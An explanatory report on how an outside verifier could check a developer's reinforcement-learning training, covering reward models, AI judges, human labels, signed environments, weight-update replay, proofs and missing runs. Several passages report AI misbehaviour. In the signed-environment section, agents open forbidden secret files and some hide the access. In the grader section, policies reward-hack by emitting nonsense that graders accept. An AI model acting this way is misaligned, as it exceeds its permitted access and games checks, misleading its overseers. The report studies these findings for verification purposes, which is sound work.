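Replaying the reinforcement-learning run does not verify how the reward model was trained. A developer could train the reward model to favour some forbidden behaviour, commit to that model, and pass every check of the later run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore call for a separate commitment to the reward model's training. That training normally uses stored pairs of answers, so a verifier can replay it like other supervised training.

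The pairs then need checking too. For DeepSeek's 66,000 helpfulness pairs, the verifier would have to check 264,000 judgements by an earlier DeepSeek model, plus those on the pairs DeepSeek discarded. The verifier might then ask how DeepSeek trained the judging model. At some point the verifier has to accept a model without tracing its history and test its behaviour instead.

### AI judges

An AI judge needs a longer specification than a reward model does. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, by Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), describes a typical case. Each task had a rubric, a list of criteria with positive or negative weights, and the judge decided whether an answer met each one. During training, the judges checked up to three criteria per call and used a low level of reasoning. For the final evaluation, stronger judges checked one criterion per call and reasoned for longer. A developer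 would have to commit to all these settings, along with the prompt, the rubric and the formula that combines the verdicts. The record also needs the exact text sent to the judge.

If the judge's weights are available and the developer records the judge's seeds and full outputs, a verifier can replay the judge's verdicts using the methods for checking rollouts.

A verifier cannot replay the judge's scoring if the judge runs behind another company's interface and that company does not share the weights or seeds. Several interfaces failed during the research by Plesner and colleagues, which was one reason some training runs never finished. The company could sign each reply to show that the reply came from its service, but the verifier would still have to trust the company to have run the stated model.

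Asking the judge again gives only weak evidence of whether the recorded verdicts were altered. If a judge gives its usual verdict 90% of the time, a repeat call will disagree with an unaltered verdict 18% of the time. If the developer reversed 1% of the recorded verdicts, the disagreement rate would rise only to 18.6%. To tell the two cases apart with a 1% chance of error either way, the verifier would need almost 80,000 repeat calls, even if it knew the rate for unaltered verdicts exactly. If the verifier could instead use replay that gave no false alarms, 459 checks would give a 99% chance of finding at least one reversed verdict.

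Developers may not lose much by choosing a judge that a verifier can replay. Plesner and colleagues trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks, with a range of judges. Training with Gemma 4 26B, a judge with publicly available weights, produced on average 95% of the improvement from the best judge in each setting. Scoring 1,000 medical answers cost 45 cents with Gemma and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6 at the more careful evaluation settings. At those prices, scoring as many answers as the example run has rollouts would cost about $1,800 with Gemma and $546,000 with Opus. The Opus figure is nearly four times the cost of the training. However, Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma after seeing the results and did not train any model with Opus as the judge.

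### Human labels

A verifier can't replay a person's judgement, so the best available evidence is a record of it made at the time, supported by new labels from other people.

With signed records, each labeller would use a private cryptographic key to sign the question, both answers, their order, the instructions and the choice. The signature shows that someone with that key approved that exact record and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the key's owner read the answers, or that the owner was a person rather than a program. A developer that issued all the keys could also sign labels for people who don't exist. An independent labelling company could hold the keys instead, but the verifier would then have to trust that company.

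In repeat labelling, the verifier gives a random sample of the pairs to new people and compares their choices with the record. Suppose two honest labellers agree on 75% of pairs. If the developer reversed 5% of the labels, agreement would fall to 72.5%. Detecting this with a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of missing the change would take about 6,700 new labels. Detecting a reversal of only 1% of the labels would take about 163,000, more than twice the number of pairs DeepSeek used for its helpfulness model. Random sampling is therefore better at detecting large-scale fabrication than small changes. If a claim concerns one subject, such as how the model responds to political questions, the verifier can have every pair on that subject relabelled.

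High agreement doesn't show that people made the labels. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, asked two people to judge 1,000 answers to mathematics and science questions and compared their judgements with those of GPT-4o. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.93. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

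If both sides mark half the answers correct, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.93 means that they agree on 96.5% of answers. Huang and colleagues took this as support for using GPT-4o as an annotator. It also makes verification harder, because a developer could replace its human labellers with GPT-4o on such tasks and agreement rates would hardly reveal the change. Low agreement does not prove fraud either, since people often disagree about which of two helpful answers is better.

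### Tools and live environments

The reward for a software agent often depends on the files and services it leaves behind. A verifier can run the grader on a saved copy of that final state, but must trust that the developer saved the right one. A stronger check is to replay the agent's recorded actions from the committed container image.

Rewards can be checked exactly in a simulated environment. *NetForge RL* (2026), an environment for training agents to defend computer networks, derives all its randomness from a seed. The times in its logs also count from a starting point set by the seed instead of the real clock. The same seed therefore reproduces every observation and reward bit for bit.

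Long rollouts are slower to repeat, but a verifier need not always start from the beginning. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) presents a training method that saves the state of a software agent's environment partway through a rollout, then restores it to try a different action. If a developer saved states in the same way for an audit, the verifier could check turns 200 to 210 of a 249-turn rollout without repeating the first 199. But saving and restoring states was one of the method's two largest overheads, so a developer would probably do it for only some rollouts.

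For an agent that uses the live internet, the verifier can feed the agent's programs the recorded replies instead of contacting the websites again. If a website signed its replies, or if the traffic passed through a relay that the verifier controlled, the verifier would have independent evidence that the replies were genuine. Some rewards depend on events that can't be repeated, such as whether a customer replied to an email. The verifier would have to treat those outcomes as testimony, like human labels.

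### Signed RL Environments

*Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, November 2026) presents a working system that records what an agent did and computes its reward from that record. This addresses a weakness of graders that check only the final state. An agent asked to replace a leaked password might do so correctly but read other secret files on the way, and the final state would be the same as if it hadn't.

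In Ghosh's system, the agent works in a container with no route to the internet. It can act only through channels that the system records:

1. A control program passes each of the agent's commands to a separate signing program, which signs the command before it runs. Afterwards, the control program records the output and a hash of every file in the workspace.
2. A network gateway signs each attempt to contact the outside. It forwards nothing, but it can send back a prepared reply.
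3. A sensor reports each time anything opens a forbidden file, whatever command caused it.
4. At the end, the system signs the final state of the services the agent used, along with their own logs.

The grader then runs in another container with no network access. It checks the signatures and gives a reward of 0 if a record is missing or altered. It scores each task requirement 0 or 1, and the final reward is 1 only if every requirement scores 1. The grader does not use the agent's account of its actions. Anyone who has the signed record and the task's grading files can recompute the reward offline, without running an AI model.

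Before releasing a task, Ghosh requires honest solutions to score 1 and scripted cheats to score 0. The release has four honest solutions and 40 cheats, including a program that prints a fake test result and an agent that sends out an encoded secret. All scored as intended in the released versions. Earlier versions had flaws, and one cheat scored 1 by writing the new password backwards in a file and reversing it when the program ran.

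Ghosh then tested three Claude models on the password task, whose instructions prohibited opening two locations that held other services' secrets. The agents opened one of these locations in 11 of 24 episodes (7 of 8 for Haiku 5.5, 3 of 8 for Sonnet 5.5 and 1 of 8 for Opus 5.5). Usually, the agent had searched the whole project for remaining copies of the old password, and the search also opened the forbidden file. Some agents hid that file from the search results, but the sensor had already recorded the access. In a second version, the instructions added that such a search also broke the rule, and they listed the files the agents could search. The agents did not break the rule in any of the 24 episodes of that version.

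In 127 episodes on eight tasks with strengthened graders, Opus 5.5 never took a shortcut that earned a reward. As Ghosh acknowledges, this is limited evidence about training, because nobody trained a policy against these graders. If an ordinary model found such a shortcut once in 1,000 attempts, there would be about an 88% chance of seeing none in 127 episodes. Even if that rate never rose, a training run the size of the example would contain about 4,000 rewarded shortcuts, and each would push the policy towards repeating it.

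The system protects the record from the agent, but an outside verifier also has to guard against cheating by the developer. In the released software, whoever sets up a task creates the signing keys. A developer could therefore sign an invented episode, or run a task many times and submit only the records it liked. To rule out invented episodes, the signing program would have to run on hardware the developer couldn't control. To rule out selective submission, the developer would have to commit to each attempt before it began. The design avoids the problem of live websites by not letting the agent reach them.

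### Correct scores and wrong behaviour

A reward can pass all of these checks and still train the wrong behavior. Huang and colleagues observed this in a training run for mathematics. A fixed rule graded each answer, and a small AI model rechecked the answers the rule rejected. They had trained this model specifically for grading, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers. After about 450 training iterations, the training rewards suddenly rose, while the rewards GPT-4o gave to samples of the policy's answers fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long string of nonsense, which the small model accepted as correct.

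A verifier who replayed that grader would have confirmed the false rewards. Comparing them with scores from another grader, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o, would have exposed the problem. The verifier could do this with the same rollouts sampled for replay. But the second grader might have the same weakness. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes policies that learned to fool both the judge used in training and a separate reference judge. In another study it reviews, nine leading AI judges shared so many errors that together they were worth only about two independent votes.

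Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. For random errors, they use the quantity

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected)

If a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, J is 0.7, and theory predicts that the policy learns about 70% as fast as with a perfect grader. At J = 0 it learns nothing, and below 0 it learns the wrong answers. This formula no longer describes the outcome when the policy can learn to cause the error:

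| Grader error | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| Reversed rewards on a random 40% of questions | Score on a mathematics test of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without errors |
| Programming tests that accept some wrong answers | Training rewards rose, but accuracy on separate tests did not change |
| Reference answers all replaced by the model's own wrong answers | Average accuracy fell by 9.8 points |
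| Accepts wrong answers containing the word "python" | Accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the error |

Plesner and colleagues found results that fit this pattern, but they did not test specifically for errors that a policy could exploit. Training worked well with many imperfect judges, although a very weak one left the smallest policy worse than before training. The evidence in the wider review is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a model from the Qwen family.

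Even a small mismatch rate can be harmful. Suppose a verifier accepts mismatches in up to 1% of rewards because test results sometimes vary even when the developer is honest. Random mismatches at that rate would probably have little effect, but a dishonest developer could use the whole allowance to reward one rare phrase or action. The verifier should therefore count the mismatched rollouts and also check whether they have something in common.

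Testing the grader before the run is not enough either. Gupta and Joshi report that one AI grader, working without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. They recommend measuring a grader's errors on the policy's answers at the start and end of training. A developer that keeps a full record of its rollouts could provide these error rates, and a verifier could check them.

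Even a judge that applies its rubric correctly can reward the wrong thing. In a medical study covered by the review, a strong judge did not become more likely to credit answers wrongly as training went on. Yet judges without access to the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, because the rubric had left out qualities they valued. A verifier can confirm that the developer used its declared rubric, but deciding whether that rubric was the right one requires a separate evaluation of the model.

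### Starting with mathematics and code

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with rule-based reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, and the evidence on graders mostly supports this. An outsider can read the grading program and see what it rewards. Huang and colleagues found that more than 99% of the answers accepted by three common mathematics rules were correct. The rules more often make the opposite mistake, rejecting 14% of correct answers on average, but this gives a policy less to exploit than accepting wrong answers would.

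Mathematics and code should be treated as separate targets. Checking a final answer against a known value, such as 77, depends on little more than a fixed program and its settings. Checking a programming task also depends on a container image, software packages, a time limit and possibly a network. Programming tests are also easier to pass with a wrong solution. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which an automated attacker found a wrong solution that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. It would be sensible to start with mathematical answers, then move to programs in frozen containers without network access, and finally to agents that use tools.

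The recommendation would leave much of frontier training unchecked. In the final stage of DeepSeek-R1, a method limited to rule-based rewards could check all the rewards in the first 1,300 steps but not in the last 400, which also used reward models. Checking only the rule-graded part of those later batches would give limited assurance, because the trainer combines all the rewards into the same weight updates. A developer could also hide something in the part that the verifier couldn't check.

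## Can the weight updates be checked?

INTELLECT-2 checked the rollouts that strangers sent but ran every weight update on its own machines, so it didn't need to check the updates. An outside verifier does need to check them, because even with genuine rollouts and correct rewards, a developer could use a higher learning rate than it declared or mix undeclared text into a batch. The policy would then learn something that the record doesn't show.

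### Replaying one step

Suppose that the verifier has accepted the rollouts and rewards of one step. To replay the step, it would:

1. Load the saved 32-bit weights and optimiser state, and check their hash against the developer's commitment.
2. Convert the rewards of each group into advantages.
3. Run the starting policy and the reference model over the finished rollouts to find the probability each gives to every token.
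4. Form the PPO ratio for each token, apply the clipping and the reference-model penalty, and compute the gradient.
5. Pass the gradient through the optimiser to get new weights.
6. Compare the new weights and optimiser state with the recorded ones.

Jaghouar and colleagues made eight updates from each set of rollouts, so a verifier would compute eight gradients, following the original batch order. Their trainer used the policy from the start of the step as the "old" policy in the PPO ratio. Every ratio in the first batch should therefore have been exactly 1, and clipping could only take effect from the second batch on, after the weights had changed.

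One step of the example run has 32.8 million tokens. Replaying it would take about 1.05 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly 10 chip-hours on an H800 at 30% of its peak speed. If the developer had saved the full state before each step, checking 20 steps would cost about $600 at $3 per chip-hour. The verifier would need several chips, because the weights and optimiser state alone take up 384 gigabytes, enough to fill almost five 80-gigabyte chips.

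An algorithm's name does not fully specify the calculation. Suppose a batch contains one rollout of 2,000 tokens and one of 8,000. The original GRPO formula averages within each rollout first, so a token in the short rollout counts four times as much as a token in the long one. Jaghouar and colleagues instead averaged over all the tokens at once, so every token counted equally. They also scaled down any gradient whose overall size exceeded 0.1 and used a learning rate of 0.0000003 after 25 warm-up steps. The developer would have to commit to all of these choices.

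Software differences can also change the weights. In the same project, training collapsed when the team used torch.compile, an optional feature of the PyTorch training library that generates faster kernels. The team suspected a single faulty kernel and switched the feature off. If a developer had honestly trained with such a kernel, a verifier replaying the run without that kernel would have got different weights.

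The final comparison also needs care. Only about 1% of the 16-bit weights change in a typical step, so a developer that skipped the update entirely would still match an honest replay on about 99% of them. The verifier should compare the 32-bit weights instead, and measure any difference against the size of the update:

relative error = distance(recorded weights, replayed weights) / distance(starting weights, replayed weights)

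A perfect match gives 0, a skipped update gives 1, and an update applied in reverse gives 2.

### Clipping near the limit

With clipping, a small numerical difference can determine whether a token contributes to the gradient. Suppose a token has a positive advantage, the upper limit on the probability ratio is 1.2 and the old policy gave the token a probability of 0.5. If its probability is now 0.5995, the ratio is 1.199 and the token contributes fully to the gradient. If its probability is 0.6005, the ratio is 1.201 and it contributes nothing. Two chips whose results differ by this 0.001 would therefore train on different sets of tokens. The same happens at the lower limit of 0.8 when the advantage is negative.

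One switched token has little effect on the weights. If the example run also made eight updates per step, each batch would contain 4.1 million tokens. If one token in 10,000 were close enough to a limit for rounding to determine which side it fell on, about 410 tokens per batch could switch. In an honest run, the switches would follow no pattern, but a dishonest developer could choose whichever outcome suited it for each of the 410 tokens.

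The developer could record one bit per token to show whether clipping removed that token, which would add only 4.1 gigabytes over the whole run. The verifier would follow the record when its own ratio was very close to a limit and object when the disagreement was clear, for example if the developer had kept a token whose ratio the verifier computed as 1.3. This would stop honest switches from spreading into later updates, but the developer could still choose whether to clip tokens in the close cases.

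### When the generator and trainer disagree

A larger numerical problem arises inside the developer's own system. The generator and the trainer load the same weights but use different kernels, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) reports an average difference of 0.0008 nats (units of natural logarithm) per token between a trainer and the standard version of the generating program vLLM. If the same average held for 8,000 tokens, the total would be 6.4 nats, and the generator would typically assign its own rollout about 600 times the probability that the trainer would.

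Several groups linked this mismatch to unstable training in 2025, but a run can also collapse for other reasons, such as badly chosen settings or a flawed reward. To isolate the effect of the mismatch, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduced VeXact, a generator that shares the trainer's kernels and gives bit-for-bit identical probabilities. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, training with vLLM began to fail after step 280, and the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. The run with VeXact reached 0.753.

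The mismatch also makes the "old" probability in the PPO ratio ambiguous. The trainer can recompute it from the finished text, as in INTELLECT-2, or use the value that the generator recorded. Neither choice prevented trouble when the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO:

| Source of the old probability | Training reward |
|---|---|
| VeXact, where both programs agree | Stayed around 0.93 |
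| vLLM rollouts, recomputed by the trainer | Fell from 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, then collapsed to almost zero after about step 1,665 |
| vLLM rollouts, recorded by the generator | Fell to about 0.4 |

In a separate test of the first ten steps of a run, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the wrong direction after an update with vLLM, for instance falling despite a positive advantage, while with VeXact every token's probability moved in the right direction. These experiments used mathematics problems and fairly small models. A mismatch doesn't always ruin a run, and when Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with recomputed probabilities, its rewards rose throughout. They recomputed the probabilities because vLLM's own were numerically unstable.

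Developers usually correct for the mismatch rather than remove it. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate it from the PPO ratio by defining

k = trainer's probability / generator's probability

with both programs using the old weights. Multiplying a token's contribution by k corrects for the generator having picked it too often or too rarely. A few tokens have enormous values of k, however, and can dominate a batch. Truncated importance sampling therefore caps k at a fixed value, while a method called IcePop drops any token whose k falls outside a set range. Other methods reject whole rollouts. In the VeXact experiments, capping k for single tokens and also rejecting the worst rollouts came close to the results without any mismatch.

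Yu and colleagues propose a cap that depends on the trainer's probability p for the token:

weight = min( k, 1 + λ(1 − p) )

With λ = 1, the cap is 1.9 for a token with a probability of 0.1, but only 1.1 for one with a probability of 0.9. The cap is higher for unlikely tokens because the same disturbance inside the network changes k much more for them. On three mixture-of-experts models, this method had the best average over five mathematics benchmarks. However, it was sensitive to how the software stored numbers. For very likely tokens, the cap became narrower than the rounding of the stored probabilities, and average accuracy fell from 34.78 to 29.02 until the researchers set a minimum width.

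These corrections create another way to cheat, because the generator's recorded probability affects the update. Suppose the trainer and the generator both gave a token a probability of 0.30, so that k is 1. A developer that falsely recorded the generator's value as 0.15 would double k to 2 and, under a cap of 2, double the token's influence. With IcePop, a false value could remove the token from the update. The developer should therefore commit to the generator's probabilities before grading, and the verifier should check them when it checks the rollout.

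In mixture-of-experts models, some trainers reduce the mismatch by sending each token to the same experts that the generator used. The replay would then also require a record of those choices.

Bitwise agreement between generator and trainer makes most of this unnecessary. If both programs always give the same probability, k is always 1 and the verifier can recompute the generator's value instead of trusting the record. VeXact works with one widely used training system, and its developers cite other kernels that give the same result when the model is split across different numbers of chips. Like other batch-invariant software, VeXact runs more slowly than standard software.

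### Rollouts of different ages

Staleness also changes these ratios. In an asynchronous run, one batch can contain rollouts from several versions of the policy. Suppose version 100 generated a token with probability 0.40. Version 102, the policy at the start of the training step, assigns it 0.46, and after a few updates the current policy assigns it 0.50. If the old probability comes from the policy at the start of the step, the ratio is 0.50 / 0.46 = 1.09 and the token contributes to the gradient. If it comes from the version that generated the rollout, the ratio is 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25 and clipping removes that contribution, assuming a positive advantage.

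The developer therefore has to declare which policy version supplies the old probability, as well as record which version generated each rollout. A false label could change the update. If version 101 gave the token a probability of 0.43, relabelling the rollout as version 101's would lower the ratio from 1.25 to 1.16, and the token would contribute to the gradient again. Replaying the rollout with version 101 should expose the false label, provided the test can distinguish neighbouring versions.

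The developer also needs to declare how old a rollout may be. Without a declared limit, it could save rollouts and use them whenever they would push the policy in a direction it wanted. In INTELLECT-2, the servers that distributed weights kept only the last five checkpoints, and the system usually discarded rollouts from older checkpoints.

### Replay within a tolerance

A verifier has three main ways to check an update, and they differ in what the verifier has to see and how much small cheating they allow:

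| | Replay within a tolerance | Exact replay with disputes | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever checks needs the weights | Yes | Yes, except the referee | No |
| Slowdown of training | Little | 1.6% to 8.2% in one test | About 2% to 10%, estimated for pre-training |
| Work to check one step | One replay | One replay, and more if the results differ | About 7 hours on 1,024 chips, estimated for pre-training |
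| Small deliberate changes | Can pass | Cannot pass in a replayed step | Can pass if the sample misses them |

Replay within a tolerance is the easiest option for the developer, which can keep using its usual fast kernels. The verifier measures the relative error of replays on runs it trusts, then accepts any replay whose error is below a limit. Attacks on proof-of-learning exploited this kind of limit. Reinforcement learning probably needs a wider one, because the limit has to cover differences caused by clipping turning on or off as well as ordinary rounding.

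Small deviations can also add up. Suppose the verifier accepts a relative error of 5%. A dishonest developer could push the weights by 5% of an update in the same direction at each of the example run's 1,000 steps, which would add up to 50 updates. Rounding errors of the same size mostly point in unrelated directions, so they would add up to only about 1.6 updates (5% × √1000). A verifier that replayed 20 steps should check whether the leftover differences point the same way, even if each one is small enough to pass.

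### Exact replay and disputes

Exact replay removes this room for cheating, but the trainer has to add numbers in the same order every time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the resulting slowdown on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on eight H100 chips. Training slowed by 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. Most of the extra time went into the backward pass of attention, which ran 23% to 82% slower. The example run's rollouts are close to the longest texts in that test, and a software agent's would be far longer, so frontier reinforcement learning may slow by more than 8.2%.

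Splitting each layer of a large model across several chips in one machine creates a further difficulty, because the chips must add up their partial results after almost every large multiplication. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the fast method for this was not repeatable for large transfers, and that the repeatable methods reduced communication speed by 64% to 89%. They propose writing a special kernel for the task. Their figure of 1.6% to 8.2% comes from a set-up that did not split layers.

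A verifier may also have different chips from the developer. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), handle this by calculating with more digits than needed and then rounding. Both chips usually round to the same value, but if one gets 2.499 and the other 2.501, rounding to a whole number gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded in close cases, and the verifier follows the log. With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. The verifier had to correct its rounding only about 20 to 25 times per step, and training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual.

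The size of the logs would be a problem at larger scale. For the small language model, they were about 20 megabytes per step of 512 tokens, or 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, one step of the example run would need 1.3 terabytes, more than three times the size of the model's weights and optimiser state. The real figure would be higher, since a larger model makes more calculations per token. The log also gives a dishonest trainer some choice, because with n close cases the trainer could pick among 2ⁿ slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this freedom is of little use, since each model would still come from the agreed data and settings.

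Gensyn's Verde avoids rounding logs by making different chips add in the same order. Verde also criticizes the rounding method for assuming, without a guarantee, that all errors stay in the extra digits. But on an A100 chip, fixing the order made training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model take 67% longer and a light form of fine-tuning on an 8-billion-parameter model take 126% longer. The published version works only with 32-bit numbers and a single chip, so it could not replay the example run. For now, a verifier would do better to use the same type of chip as the developer.

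If an exact replay gives a different hash, the hash alone doesn't show who made the mistake. The developer could accuse the verifier of using the wrong software, or of inventing a violation. Verde lets a referee with little computing power settle the dispute. For the example run, with a saved state every 50 steps, it could work like this:

1. The developer and the verifier compare the hashes of their saved states and find the first interval in which they disagree.
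2. Both rerun its 50 steps, hash the state after each one and find the first step that differs.
3. Both rerun that step and hash the inputs and outputs of every operation, such as a matrix multiplication.
4. The referee takes the first operation on which they disagree, runs it and sees whose result is right.

Each side would repeat 51 of the 1,000 steps. Gensyn estimates that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model. Sometimes the referee doesn't need to calculate anything, because the hashes show that one side used the wrong input or operation.

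Gensyn tested the method on ordinary training and fine-tuning, but it should extend to the calculations specific to reinforcement learning, because advantages, ratios and clipping are operations like any other. If one side computed a ratio of 1.199 and kept the token, while the other computed 1.201 and dropped it, the search would lead back to the earlier operation where their numbers first differed. The two sides would have to agree on the rollouts and rewards beforehand, since the referee can only judge calculations on agreed inputs.

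The method guarantees a correct result only if at least one side is honest. This may be a reasonable assumption for two rival states, since neither would help the other cheat. A neutral referee would see the contents of only one operation, but the rival doing the replay would still need the weights and the rollouts. The replay would therefore have to run on a cluster that both sides trusted, or the developer would have to prove the update was correct without revealing the weights or the rollouts.

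### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof turns a calculation into many equations, called constraints, and shows that they all hold. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one multiplication and addition, in the number formats that AI chips use, needs about 90 constraints. At that rate, proving every matrix multiplication in a training step of a 405-billion-parameter model would take about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints. Their design samples 4,605 entries from most of the matrices, which reduces the total to about 2.6 × 10¹³. They expect 1,024 graphics chips to prove a step in about 7 hours, for about $14,000.

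A verifier would need only a few proofs of that size. The researchers' suggested audit of a $100 million training run consists of 10 proofs of full steps, 600 of intermediate size, and 10,000 of single operations. Together they would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of the training budget.

These are design estimates for pre-training, and nobody has built the system. They assume a speed of a million constraints per second on each chip and a batch of 2,048 tokens. Each entry in a weight's gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the batch. A batch of 512 rollouts from the example run has 4.1 million tokens, so proving a sampled gradient entry would involve about 2,000 times as many terms. The developer could reduce this number by proving only some parts of the sum, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not worked out such a scheme for reinforcement learning.

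The greatest uncertainty is still the backward pass, which nobody has proved for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set a first target of just 1 million parameters and say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

Existing proofs of training cover easier cases. *VeriLoRA* (2025) presents the first proof system for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. For a 7-billion-parameter model, proving one step requires processing 2.9 terabytes of data in the chip's memory, so the software has to handle one layer at a time. According to *Verifiable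 Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), such a proof fails if the provider skips an update, changes the order of updates or alters a setting.

These proofs first convert the model's numbers to a simpler format, which is a particular problem for reinforcement learning because of clipping. A ratio that was 1.199 in the real run might become 1.201 after the conversion. The proof would then show a correct update, but not the one that produced the developer's weights. Proving the chips' own arithmetic, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues intend to do, would avoid this. None of the representative systems in the November 2026 review by Xia and colleagues proves a reinforcement-learning step, and nobody appears to have published such a proof.

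The main obstacle to checking weight updates is proving the backward passes, not the reinforcement-learning formulas. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *zkLLMPoT* that PPO and GRPO use the same network as ordinary training and change only the number that training tries to improve. They consider it impractical at present to prove every backward pass of a large language model, so their system instead proves how well the finished checkpoint performs. The developer commits to the checkpoint, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves the checkpoint's performance on them. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. Such a proof could confirm a claim about what the model can do after training, but it gives no evidence of which tasks, graders or updates produced the ability.

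Proofs of the forward pass, in which a model only reads or writes text, are becoming much faster. The vendor of Attestable, a system listed by Xia and colleagues, reports proving the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second on one H100. At that speed, proving a rollout of 8,000 tokens would take about two and a half minutes, and proving a sample of 459 rollouts would take about 19 hours. The older system cited by Karvonen and colleagues would have needed 245 days for one rollout. A developer may therefore be able to prove that the probabilities, ratios and clipping of sampled tokens were computed correctly well before anyone can do the same for the gradient that the trainer computed from them.

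## How would a verifier know that nothing was left out of the record?

Replay can test only the entries that are in the record. If a developer carries out two reinforcement-learning runs and records only one, a verifier can replay every rollout, reward and weight update in the record and find nothing wrong. Hashes don't solve this problem. *Auditability Is Not One Property* warns that even an intact hash chain does not show that the claimed training produced the record.

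A complete record here means one with nothing left out. (*Training Witnesses* uses "complete" in the cryptographic sense, that honest runs always pass.)

How much a missing run matters depends on the claim. Suppose a developer copies the example policy at step 600 and trains the copy on something else. If the copy's weights later replaced those of the declared run, the chain of updates would break at the step where the replacement happened, and replaying that step would expose it. A claim about how the developer trained one model can therefore hold even if other runs exist, as long as the verifier checks everything that entered the declared run. But a single missing run can invalidate a claim about the developer as a whole, such as its total compute or the absence of a forbidden practice.

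### Small runs and ordinary-looking work

Pre-training offers some simple checks for missing work. In the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a developer that trained on ten times the declared data would fail to match about nine in ten sampled inputs to its committed dataset. A device on the network cables can also detect extra training steps by counting the gradient exchanges that machines make at every step. Neither check covers rollout generation. Developers may discard any number of rollouts, so a verifier can't infer the number generated from the number of updates. A policy that fits in one machine can also generate text without exchanging anything with other machines.

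Generation during training also resembles ordinary service to users. A model does the same computation whether it solves a mathematics problem for a customer or for a grader, and the two cases differ in what the developer does with the answer afterwards.

Reinforcement-learning runs can also be very small. The example run takes 12,000 to 47,000 chip-hours, or 7 to 28 minutes on a cluster of 100,000 chips. Research runs are smaller still. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes runs of 200 updates on 12,800 rollouts. At the maximum length allowed, those rollouts would contain 131 million tokens, or 0.4% of the example run's total. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only projects that use thousands of chips for multiple months, whereas the example run would occupy 1,000 chips for two days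 at most.

Finally, fine-tuning a second model on the answers of a model trained in an unrecorded run can transfer the gains from that run. The record of the fine-tuning could be complete and accurate even though the earlier run appears nowhere.

### Witnesses outside the developer's control

Evidence of missing work has to come from outside the developer's own record. Baker and colleagues set out six possible sources, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews. The middle column below shows how each applies to reinforcement learning.

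| Source of evidence | What it could show about a reinforcement-learning run | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which generator and trainer programs ran on each chip | Some features are common, but not secure enough against a hostile state |
| Network taps | Which rollouts and weights crossed a monitored cable | Commercial taps exist, but no complete verification system |
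| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | Whether the chips did more work than the developer declared | Researchers have tested them on graphics chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | That an undeclared run existed, and its purpose | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between the record and people's accounts | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Undeclared projects and data centres | States already do this |

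Baker and colleagues think each source could eventually provide meaningful assurance by itself, but they expect that a determined state could get around the technical ones until much more research is done.

### One challenge, from cable to verdict

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Stock exchanges already use taps to keep records for regulators, and Deutsche Börse has 60 such devices in Frankfurt. For AI, the most detailed plan is by Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It assumes that the developer and the verifier are rival states, and that neither trusts any chip made by the other. One request to a model would go through the system as follows:

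1. The request enters a monitored group of machines through a tapped cable, and the answer leaves through the same cable, mixed with all the other traffic.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in small groups of packets without interpreting it. An optical splitter sends identical copies of the hashes to the developer and the verifier, who each note when they arrive.
3. The developer recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap sent out nothing else. It stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what each stretch of hashes represents.
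4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends this challenge through a one-way link into a sealed room inside the developer's data centre.
5. The developer supplies the original traffic, the manifest entries and the technical details needed for replay.
6. Three separate sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, check the traffic against the hashes and run the model again on the request.
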